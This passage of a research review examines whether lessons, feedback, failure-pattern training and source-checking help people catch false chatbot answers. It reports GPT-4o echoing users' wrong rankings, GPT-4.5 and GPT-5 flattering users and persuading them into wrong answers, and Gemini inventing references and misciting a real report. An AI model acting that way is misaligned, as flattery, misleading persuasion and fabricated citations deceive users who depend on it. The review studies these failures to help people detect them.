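In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to prevent errors by changing what people type. They recruited 60 adults with little chatbot experience and an average age of 50. The participants ranked items by importance for survival in imaginary emergencies, discussed each ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after it.

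Participants' first lists contained an average of about two items that were not among the experts' top six. The more of these items a person listed, the more such items GPT-4o tended to recommend, so people who knew less got worse advice. The final ranking was also worse when GPT-4o repeated more of a person's mistakes.

All the participants watched a video about AI and its tendency to agree with users. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to receive general advice on clear prompts. The others learned to discourage agreement by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

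After the lesson on agreement, GPT-4o became much less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position on its own list (an odds ratio of 0.26, compared with the other group's change). But it still recommended the wrong items about as often, and people's final rankings did not improve, although Koyuturk and colleagues describe the reduced copying as better advice. The group that learned about agreement also started with a stronger match between its rankings and GPT-4o's on the shared wrong items, so some of the later fall in that match may have been a return to normal.

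Both groups watched the video about agreement, so the trial can't show whether knowing about the problem helps by itself. It compared two sets of prompting advice, and the more specialised set didn't lead to better decisions.

### Two hours in a French school

The longest lesson was a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). It covered how language models generate text, why they make errors and why fluent answers still need scrutiny. As a class, the pupils discussed typical problems in chatbot answers. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

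Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the important details, and three left some out, so that the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer. The pupils didn't know this. For each problem, they used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged the chatbot's answer, asked more questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words. A control group did the same without the workshop.

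| | Workshop (76 pupils) | Control (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Told good prompts from poor ones (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest result was for follow-up questions, with an effect size of 0.80. The workshop pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been good, which suggests they were better at recognising inadequate answers. But this comparison covers only the prompts that pupils accepted, and the workshop pupils had rejected more of the poor ones. The difference in d′ for the prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

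Pupils in the control group who replaced a good prompt with their own tended to get worse results, while workshop pupils who made the same change did not. This suggests that the workshop taught something more useful than a habit of rejecting suggestions. Follow-up questions were associated with better answers among workshop pupils but not in the control group, so the workshop may also have taught pupils what to ask.

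The study is weaker than a randomized trial because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable. Their analysis allowed for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for similarities between classmates, so the published p-values may be too low, especially the one for the difference in final scores (p = 0.040). Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less interested than their classmates, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

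A fluent error can also be harder to spot than a vague answer. A pupil can compare a vague answer with the exercise sheet and see that the chatbot has left out half of the problem. An answer with a wrong fact may cover the whole problem in clear sentences, and a follow-up question may produce another answer like it. Clerc and colleagues varied the quality of the prompts, not the truth of the answers, and they state that checking facts against outside sources was beyond the scope of the workshop.

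### Knowing about errors and catching them

People who know how often an AI is wrong still have to work out which of its answers are wrong. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate most accurately (22%, compared with the true 17%), but they also followed its wrong advice more often than the groups that had received accuracy figures.

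People can also distrust an AI without using that distrust well. The Paderborn participants reported less trust in the AI after its advice became much worse, and their trust stayed lower when the advice improved. Yet they sorted images as well with the restored advice as they had at the beginning, so they seem to have gone back to using it in much the same way.

Puppart and Aru suggest that the Estonian students were already well aware of ChatGPT's limitations. After reading the text, the lesson group reported learning more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. If the students did already know about these, telling them again was unlikely to help, and they lacked a way to find the flaw in a particular answer.

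Questionnaires are a poor substitute for a test of behaviour. The LLMimic exercise raised people's scores on an AI literacy scale, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, and the scores did not explain the exercise's effect. In the French study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with their final scores (r = 0.01). A school that surveyed its pupils after a course could easily conclude that the course had worked when it hadn't, or miss a real change in the pupils' behaviour.

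People who think they know a lot about AI may misjudge their own work more than others do. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. The researchers promised participants extra pay for accurately estimating their own performance. ChatGPT users did better but overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident. Most users sent only one prompt per question, and often just copied in the question and accepted the answer.

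This doesn't show that lessons about AI cause overconfidence. Nobody assigned people to become AI-literate, and people who overrate their knowledge will probably overrate their test performance too. Overestimating a score is also different from accepting a false answer, although someone who feels sure of an answer has less reason to check it.

Other research links knowledge of AI with better use of it. Puppart and Aru cite Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who found that people with more background knowledge tended to over-rely and under-rely on AI less. They also cite Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who found that clinicians unfamiliar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who were extremely familiar with it. The first result suggests better discernment. The second could come from doubt alone, because it measures how often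 clinicians agreed with the AI, not whether they were right to. Neither result shows what a lesson would do, since people who have studied AI for years differ from others in much more than what a four-minute text can teach.

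## Practice with feedback and lessons on specific failure patterns

Texts and workshops about how chatbots fail have shown little sign of making people better at spotting false answers. People might learn more from a model's actual mistakes. They can practise with a chatbot and find out after each answer whether it was right, or a teacher can tell them which kinds of question the chatbot tends to get wrong.

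### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to decide whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would have the smoother surface. The questions were so hard that participants got only about half right, no better than guessing.

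Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The instructions warned that the advisor might be wrong and told people to think critically. The advisor was usually a language model, and the researchers had told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

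In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did the same without learning the answers. The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about.

| Adviser's record | Switched, when told the answers | Switched, when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

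People who got no feedback were persuaded as much by an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four as by one that had been right every time. They rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes than the others, but didn't act on that difference. People who got feedback became warier of the bad adviser, though most still followed it.

### Talked out of a right answer

The figures in the paper's summary come from the third experiment, which had 420 students. The researchers randomly chose who would get feedback. The fifth question was now the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had no conversation and just saw a one-line message from the adviser naming an answer.

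| | Gave up the right answer, when told the earlier answers | Gave up the right answer, when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, adviser previously always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, adviser previously always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line message, previously always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line message, previously always wrong | 6% | 16% |

The 67% and 21% show that people relied more on the better adviser, but everyone who followed their adviser on this question swapped a right answer for a wrong one. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but left them more exposed to the good adviser's one mistake. Jones and colleagues don't report a separate test of the gap between 67% and 38%, but with roughly 50 people in each group it is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.

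A leading chatbot is much more like the good adviser than the bad one on everyday questions. Someone who practised with it and got honest feedback would rightly learn to trust it more. Their overall accuracy might well improve, but they would probably miss its occasional fluent errors more often than before.

### Distrust or discernment

If feedback had taught people to recognise false arguments, they should have accepted true ones more often than false ones. The third experiment can't test this because its last argument was always false. In the first experiment, half of the last arguments were true. People accepted 76% of the true ones and 82% of the false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

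Jones and colleagues expected people who had repeatedly caught the adviser out to weigh its arguments more carefully and so respond better to true ones. But on their measure of confidence, the truth had less of an advantage among people with the bad adviser than among people with the good one. People with the bad adviser had learned to distrust it, and they distrusted its good arguments too.

The fourth experiment replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and gave some people a human adviser, another participant whom the researchers had also told what to argue. All 263 decision-makers were American adults, and all got feedback. The last question was one they felt sure about, whether or not they were right. People switched to the model's answer 90% of the time when it had a perfect record, compared with 55% when it had been right only half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which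 did not differ significantly.

The table puts the last arguments from both experiments into signal detection terms, with the usual caution about values that come from group averages.

| | False arguments rejected | True arguments rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, model, unsure participants | 18% | 24% | −0.21 | 0.81 |
| Fourth experiment, model, confident participants | 37% | 22% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
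| Fourth experiment, human, confident participants | 67% | 35% | 0.83 | −0.03 |

People told true from false much better when another person was arguing than when GPT-5 was. With GPT-5, the difference between true and false arguments was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Confidence seems to explain most of the improvement between the first row and the second. When Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments, the truth had an advantage of only about one percentage point among people who had been 50% sure of their own answer, and about 17 points among people who had been 90% sure. Most of the protection came from what people already knew, and people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. Confidence was also a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

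Shaw and Nave got a more hopeful result when they paid people for accuracy and gave immediate feedback, but they used short puzzles that people could solve by thinking harder. Jones and colleagues did not pay for accuracy, and they told the adviser to be as persuasive as possible even when its answer was false. Feedback may therefore teach discernment when people can check the reasoning themselves and have a motive to do so.

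Outside a classroom, feedback this quick and clear is rare. Someone who follows a chatbot's dietary advice may wait years for a result, and even then they can't be sure the advice caused it.

### Teaching people where a model fails

People who can't judge an individual answer might still learn which questions not to give the model. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds such questions automatically and turns them into lessons. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into four stages.

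1. Sort. Researchers give the AI questions with known answers and separate its successes from its failures. Mozannar and colleagues also recorded how well people did alone and when they chose to use the AI.
2. Describe. A program groups similar questions on which people should change how much they rely on the AI, and a language model describes each group in words. The program then finds examples that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model rewrites it. One description of road photographs began as highways at night in various weather. Two rounds later it also specified that the road was clear of traffic.
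3. Teach. Each description becomes a rule about when to use or ignore the AI. The learner tries an example with the AI's answer on view and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule and look through more examples. At the end they repeat any lessons they got wrong.
4. Test. The researchers measure whether the lessons helped.

In an earlier version, learners had to work out the descriptions themselves. Only half got them right, and those who did performed better, so Mozannar and colleagues began to supply the descriptions.

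The lessons worked for photographs, in a task where people had to say whether a blurred road scene contained a traffic light. The AI alone was right 78% of the time, and people working alone were right 72% of the time. According to the conference slides for *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, people using the AI were right 77.2% of the time without the lessons and 82.6% with them.

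The lessons did not improve people's accuracy when they worked with a language model. People answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, while seeing GPT-3.5's answer and a one-sentence explanation. They got 75.0% right without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Showing the rules next to the questions without any lessons made people do worse.

The slides suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often contained signs that it had failed, such as a statement that none of the options was clearly right. If so, untrained people could already tell when to ignore it, and the lessons could add little. The lessons might be more useful with a model whose explanations contain fewer such signs, but Mozannar and colleagues' experiment can't show that.

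### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues looked for other explanations. GPT-3.5's errors may have been too scattered to teach, the automatic descriptions may have been poor, or the researchers may have measured the wrong outcome.

A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and if the model often fails when the pattern is present. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties as follows:

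coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 200 maths questions and gets 60 wrong and 140 right. The numbers below are invented, and a question can belong to more than one group.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 24 | 16 | 40% | 1.5 |
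| Word problems | 42 | 78 | 70% | 0.54 |
| Leap years | 3 | 1 | 5% | 3.0 |

A student who rejects every answer about fractions and accepts all the others will catch 24 of the 60 errors. A rule's coverage is therefore the hit rate of a student who follows it perfectly and does nothing else. This student also rejects 16 of the 140 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 11%, so d′ is about 0.95. A student who follows the rule about word problems catches far more errors but also rejects 56% of the right answers, and d′ falls to 0.38. The leap-year rule is usually right when it applies, but a student who follows it catches only three errors.

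Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. They acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the stakes. At 0.5, a student who followed a rule not to use the model would reject two right answers for every wrong one, so it would usually be better to advise students to check the answers.

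Teachable patterns did exist in the models' errors on MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled with 49 skills, such as solving linear equations. Five skills passed the threshold for GPT-3.5 and together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill passed, and it covered 11.2%, so a student who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no rule for almost nine-tenths of the model's errors on these problems.

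The descriptions were a bigger problem. Stringham and colleagues used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each automatic description matched the known patterns. Descriptions from the 2023 study's method never averaged more than 3.25. Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common did better in most cases, with averages of up to 4.47. For abstract algebra, one description from the older method mentioned "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would give a student little help in deciding which maths questions to avoid.

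### Predicting an error and answering the question

Stringham and colleagues also argue that the 2023 study measured the wrong outcome. Mozannar and colleagues counted how many questions people got right with the AI's help, while Stringham and colleagues asked whether people could tell in advance when the AI would fail.

Twenty people saw 20 MMLU questions and said for each one whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then studied the rules about GPT-3.5 from the 2023 study and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the effect was large (d = 0.88), but the improvement was very uneven.

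| Type of question | Judged correctly before | Judged correctly after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| Not covered by any rule | 0% | 63% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People did well on most subjects the rules covered and badly on several the rules left out. One rule was that the AI was good at sociology, and people seem to have applied it to moral dilemmas too. Before the lesson, they predicted that the AI would fail on 16 of the moral dilemma questions, and afterwards on only three. A rule can therefore lead people to trust wrong answers they would otherwise have doubted.

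The study is weak evidence that such lessons would help the general public. It had no control group, and people judged the same questions twice in one sitting of up to 75 minutes. The right response to questions that no rule covered was "uncertain", which participants had little reason to choose before they learned the rules. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues first tried to recruit online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six people in a pilot to have understood the task.

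Predicting a model's errors and answering the questions correctly are different skills. A person may learn that a model is bad at abstract algebra without being able to do any themselves. Suppose the model gets half of the four-option algebra questions right. The person will score 50% if they follow it, but only about 25% if they reject its answers and guess among all four options. Rejecting the answers would count in their favor on a measure of how well they predict errors, even though it would lower the number of questions they get right.

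Knowing that an answer is risky helps only if people have an alternative to accepting it, such as working out the answer themselves, looking it up, asking an expert or leaving the question alone. The MMLU participants had to pick an answer. People judging road photographs could look for the traffic light themselves, which may be another reason the lessons worked there. Stringham and colleagues leave open what to advise someone who knows they shouldn't rely on the model but can't do the task without it.

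### When the model changes

A lesson about a model's weaknesses can go out of date with the next release. In the invented example, suppose a new model gets 38 of the 40 fraction questions right. A student who still follows the old rule now rejects 38 right answers to catch two wrong ones. The lesson now causes under-reliance, and the student can't see from the screen that it is out of date.

The research has the same difficulty. Stringham and colleagues' December 2025 study taught people about GPT-3.5's errors because it reused the 2023 materials for comparison. Jones and colleagues had to change models between experiments because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When arguing for a falsehood, GPT-5 also made more statements that were misleading without being false. Flattery was associated with successful persuasion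 in these experiments, so a teacher might reasonably have warned students about it, but the change of model would have made that warning much less useful.

A school that taught failure patterns would have to repeat the sorting and describing for every new model its students used. Stringham and colleagues therefore consider automation essential, but they found the automatic descriptions to be the weakest part of the method. Broad lessons, such as that models are less reliable about rare facts, should last longer but leave more for the student to work out.

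### Experiencing failures during training

Training might instead give people a habit of checking, which doesn't depend on knowing a particular model's weaknesses. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators have long worried about *complacency*, meaning monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing a machine's failures makes people less complacent than only hearing about them.

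Twenty-four engineering students learned to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The trainers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid then failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

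In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults and then missed one. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced some. The groups were very small, but so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the first group had learned from the earlier miss what they had not learned from the warning.

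The benefit didn't carry over to another kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid reported a fault but named the wrong one. About 74% of the students made the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't watch more closely for faults the aid had failed to report.

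The students distrusted the function that had failed rather than becoming suspicious of everything, which is encouraging in one way. But it also suggests that a chatbot user who has been embarrassed by an invented reference may start to check references but not dates or drug doses. A course would need to include each kind of error that people should learn to catch.

Checking also wasn't always enough, since one in five of the students who made the wrong repair had looked at all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. But students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who missed it.

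The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Bahner and colleagues' results are compatible with most of this. Students who practised with a perfect aid gained no protection from the practice. Practice that includes failures can reduce the problem, but even students who had experienced failures still made mistakes.

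### Learning how sure to be

A person who knew how far to trust their own judgement could check the answers they were least sure about. Their confidence would need to be *calibrated*, so that about 70% of the things they considered 70% likely turned out to be true.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 people estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised first with the right answers and then with an AI's predictions, then took a test without either. The AI was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its verdicts.

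Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration error fell by about a third, because people gave fewer extreme estimates. But the group did not improve more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. People had become less confident in general, without learning which cells they should be less confident about.

Better calibration is of limited help in spotting false answers. If half of a chatbot's answers were false, someone who gave every answer a 50% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the true answers from the false ones. Better calibration might still lead an overconfident person to check more often. The experiment tested people in the same session and on the same kind of image, so it can't show whether the modesty lasts or extends to written answers.

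### Practice with known-good and known-bad cases

Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes an exercise that doesn't go out of date when models change, because students test whatever chatbot they are using. A chemistry teacher prepares a set of laboratory results known to be right and a copy with one fact altered, such as a unit. Students give each version to the chatbot in a separate conversation and ask it to evaluate the results. They then tell it that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what, and finally ask for a line-by-line check. Students compare the chatbot's replies with calculations they can verify by hand.

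The unaltered case is the most useful part of the design. A chatbot that criticised everything would find every planted error, and students would learn that its criticism meant little only when it criticised the good case too. This shows them why they shouldn't treat a chatbot's agreement as confirmation or always take its criticism as a sign of care.

Lavinda tried the exercise in July 2026 with the free version of ChatGPT, using one sound case and five altered ones. ChatGPT's first replies identified three of the five errors, and it found the other two after the remark about the teaching assistant. In one of those two cases, it pointed out that a unit was wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on the mistake, so a student who stopped reading after the correction would have missed the remaining error. It also raised speculative doubts about the sound case, though it got the calculation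 right.

Six conversations are too few to estimate reliably how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes, and Lavinda has not yet assessed any learners. The exercise also tests the chatbot's judgement more than the student's, so a teacher would still have to test separately whether students had become better at judging new answers without the answer key.

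## Checking a chatbot's answer against outside sources

Students can check a chemistry calculation by redoing it by hand, but they need an outside source to check a date or the contents of a report. The obvious method to borrow is lateral reading, which means judging a website by looking up what other sources say about it. The method has to be adapted because a chatbot's answer has no hidden owner to uncover, unlike a website such as minimumwage.com. The answer blends many sources and may name none of them.

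Laflen (2026), in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, describes a technical writing class in which students asked ChatGPT to define terms about electronic waste. They looked up which version they were using and how recent its training data was, then compared its definition with three to five others online. Most of the definitions were accurate, but one student who asked about "end of use" received a definition that better suited "end of life". She knew neither term beforehand and noticed the mistake only when she compared sources; knowing the version of ChatGPT would not have helped her find it.

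### How the method changes

Teachers and librarians have adapted lateral reading so that readers investigate individual claims instead of the website's owner.

1. Split the answer into claims. A library guide from Kalamazoo College calls this "fractionation". Each claim should be specific enough to search for, and one sentence may contain several.
2. Choose the claims that matter. Checking everything takes too long, so it makes sense to start with claims that would change a decision if they were false, and with exact details such as names, numbers and references.
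3. Search for each claim independently. Metzger, in *SIFT Verification Method for GenAI Tools*, has first-year students at Northeastern University do this before they open any source the chatbot cited. Those sources may be real and still leave out the other side of a dispute. As with false news stories, neutral search terms are safer than the original wording.
4. Open the cited source, or search for its title if there is no link.
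5. Find the relevant passage and check that it supports the chatbot's sentence.

Metzger's exercise uses SIFT, a checking method that the information literacy expert Mike Caulfield designed for articles and websites. The letters stand for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. With a chatbot, finding better coverage and tracing claims are the most useful steps.

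### A worked example

Laflen asked Google's Gemini for a paper, with real sources, arguing that buildings should not have stairs. Gemini supplied three references. Two were articles that did not exist, attributed to real American safety and health organisations. The World Health Organization report it cited was real, but it did not call for the elimination of stairs. This short answer is invented, but it uses two of Gemini's references:

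> Falls on stairs can cause broken bones and head injuries. According to the National Safety Council's article *Safety at Home: Falls* (2023), most of these falls happen at home. The World Health Organization's *World Report on Disability* recommends that new buildings have no stairs.

| Claim | Search for the claim | Open the cited source | Compare it with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on stairs can cause broken bones and head injuries | Plenty of support | None cited | – |
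| Most of these falls happen at home | Could go either way | **No such article** | – |
| The World Health Organization recommends buildings without stairs | No sign of this | The report exists | **No such recommendation** |

The reader can check the claim about injuries with just a search. For the claim about homes, the reader looks for the article and can't find it. The National Safety Council does have web pages with similar names, and a hurried reader might mistake one of them for the missing article.

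A claim can be true even if its reference is invented, so someone who rejects every claim with an invented reference will reject some true ones. If an independent search finds good evidence that most of these falls happen at home, the reader should keep the claim and drop the reference.

The claim about the World Health Organization is the easiest to get wrong. The cited report has a respectable publisher and a working link, so a reader who only checks that sources exist would accept the claim. To check the claim itself, the reader has to open the report and search it for "stairs".

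This kind of error will probably matter more as invented references become rarer. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites research by Volk and colleagues (2025), who found that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus were invented. Laflen expects chatbots to go on misinterpreting real sources even if they stop inventing them.

Checking a chatbot's answer takes far longer than getting it. The fact checker who looked at minimumwage.com needed a little over two minutes to check one organisation, so an expert might need six minutes or more to check three claims. Metzger gives pairs of students about 15 minutes to search independently and another 10 to trace the chatbot's sources. On his first attempt, the class ran out of time and he had to move the tracing to the next lesson. In *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), eight people tried to check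 a claim with ordinary web tools, and many gave up within five minutes. Few people will spend this long checking an answer about a recipe, though they might for one about a medicine.

### Lessons for schools, and the case for them

Several organisations now teach this kind of checking. The Digital Inquiry Group, formerly Sam Wineburg's research group at Stanford, offers the lesson *AI Chatbot Claims* with the civic education organisation iCivics. Students learn how chatbots produce information and then investigate a chatbot's claims by lateral reading. Stanford's CRAFT project, which publishes AI lessons for schools, has a 60-minute lesson by Mah, *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, that also covers how to prompt for better information. In Common Sense Education's 45-minute lesson *How to SIFT with AI*, students investigate an AI-written article and practise looking for evidence against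 a claim they would like to be true.

University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes two university chemistry courses in which students wrote essays with chatbots and had to check every suggested citation for accuracy and relevance. These checks would catch both the invented article about falls and the misused report.

*What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2024) makes the best argument for these lessons. Wineburg and Ziv object to the MIT professor Hal Abelson's advice that students question anything that "sounds fishy", because students don't yet know much and so are badly placed to notice what sounds wrong. In their example, only someone who already knew the history would find anything odd in a chatbot's account of the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. According to the chatbot, an unknown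 British soldier fired first, and two or three British soldiers died. In fact, nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldiers died.

Their argument is convincing, but it poses a problem for anyone choosing which claims to check. A student who can't tell which details are suspicious has to choose by importance. Someone writing about who started the battle, for example, would probably look up the first shot but not the number of deaths. Knowledge also helps people choose search terms and judge the results. Wineburg himself, quoted by the Digital Inquiry Group, sees "no indication" that students have the skills to check a model's response. Lessons therefore have to teach students how to search as well as tell them to verify answers.

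*AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a pilot study by Wineburg's group in which students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student praised the answer for covering everything you could think to ask. The group is now trying out lessons in which students ask the chatbot to cite sources and steer it away from Reddit threads and towards experts. Students still have to open those sources to check the answer.

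### The missing trial

No controlled trial appears to have tested whether lateral reading lessons, or the older courses on judging websites and news, change how often people accept a chatbot's false answers. The claim that these skills carry over to chatbots is therefore a plausible guess.

The most relevant study of a lesson has no control group. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues taught a two-and-a-half-hour lesson at an American summer course for high school students in June 2025, and 19 students took part in the research. The lesson covered why models make things up, how web search can help a model, and how to check answers against other sources. Before and after the lesson, the students answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé's tour had come to Chicago, and, in a separate task, found ten links to support their side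 of a debate.

Before the lesson, all 19 students already agreed that language models can produce inaccurate output, but only 11 took any precaution on the current events task, 10 checked that all their links existed, and four did both. After the lesson, students took precautions much more often on current events but hardly more often with citations.

The improvement on current events is weaker evidence of checking than it appears. Li and colleagues counted the use of any tool other than a chatbot without web access as a precaution, so a student who switched to a chatbot with web access and believed its answers without checking them would have counted. Switching is sensible for a question about recent news and avoids one cause of error, but it doesn't show that the student could catch a mistake.

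Neither of the two stronger studies tested whether teaching people to check outside sources helps them judge chatbot answers. The French school workshop by Clerc and colleagues had a control group and used real chatbot answers, but it didn't teach this kind of checking. The German trial in *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* taught a search strategy much like the one a chatbot user needs, but tested it on news. Two weeks later, discernment in that trial had risen in every group, including the control group, and the trained groups' small lead was no longer detectable.

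Lateral reading courses may help somewhat with chatbots, because searching for a claim is the same task whether it came from a website or a chatbot. But people may not think to search, because the courses teach students to leave an unfamiliar page, and a chatbot they use every day is familiar. A trial would need to let people search freely without reminding them to.

### Sources on the screen

Many chatbots now list sources under their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether this helps in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 American adults hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The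 sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

These values of d′ and c are again rough. Some values of d′ are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's false answers tended to look more plausible than its true ones. With sources, people rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, so they became more discerning, not just more doubtful. Explanations mostly made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong.

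Even with sources available, people accepted about two-thirds or more of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. On questions where Theta was wrong, people answered 37% correctly when they opened a source and 24% when they didn't. On questions where Theta was right, they answered 82% correctly when they opened a source and 75% when they didn't. They spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with about one minute otherwise.

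That improvement is worth an extra minute, but opening a source may not have caused all of it, because people chose whether to click, and careful people probably click more. Even with a mostly accurate source open, people still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Some may not have read far enough, or may not have noticed that the source contradicted Theta.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources also raised participants' confidence in the final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

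People describe themselves as more diligent than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used a chatbot at least monthly, and only 39 said they never verified its answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since someone can check a medical answer at home and not bother with a quiz about Brazil. But a survey is a poor guide to how often people open a source.

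### Confidence scores and highlighted words

Designers could also show where the model's confidence is low, to help readers choose which claims to check. So far, this has worked less well than showing sources.

A confidence score is easy to misread. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source icons slightly changed people's impressions of a chatbot, but the effects disappeared once they learned whether its answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether the labels help people find errors.

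In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) randomly assigned 192 people to see no uncertainty information, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on words with high model uncertainty. Everyone worked on eight difficult medical questions, and the model's answers to four of them were wrong. Participants could open links and search the web.

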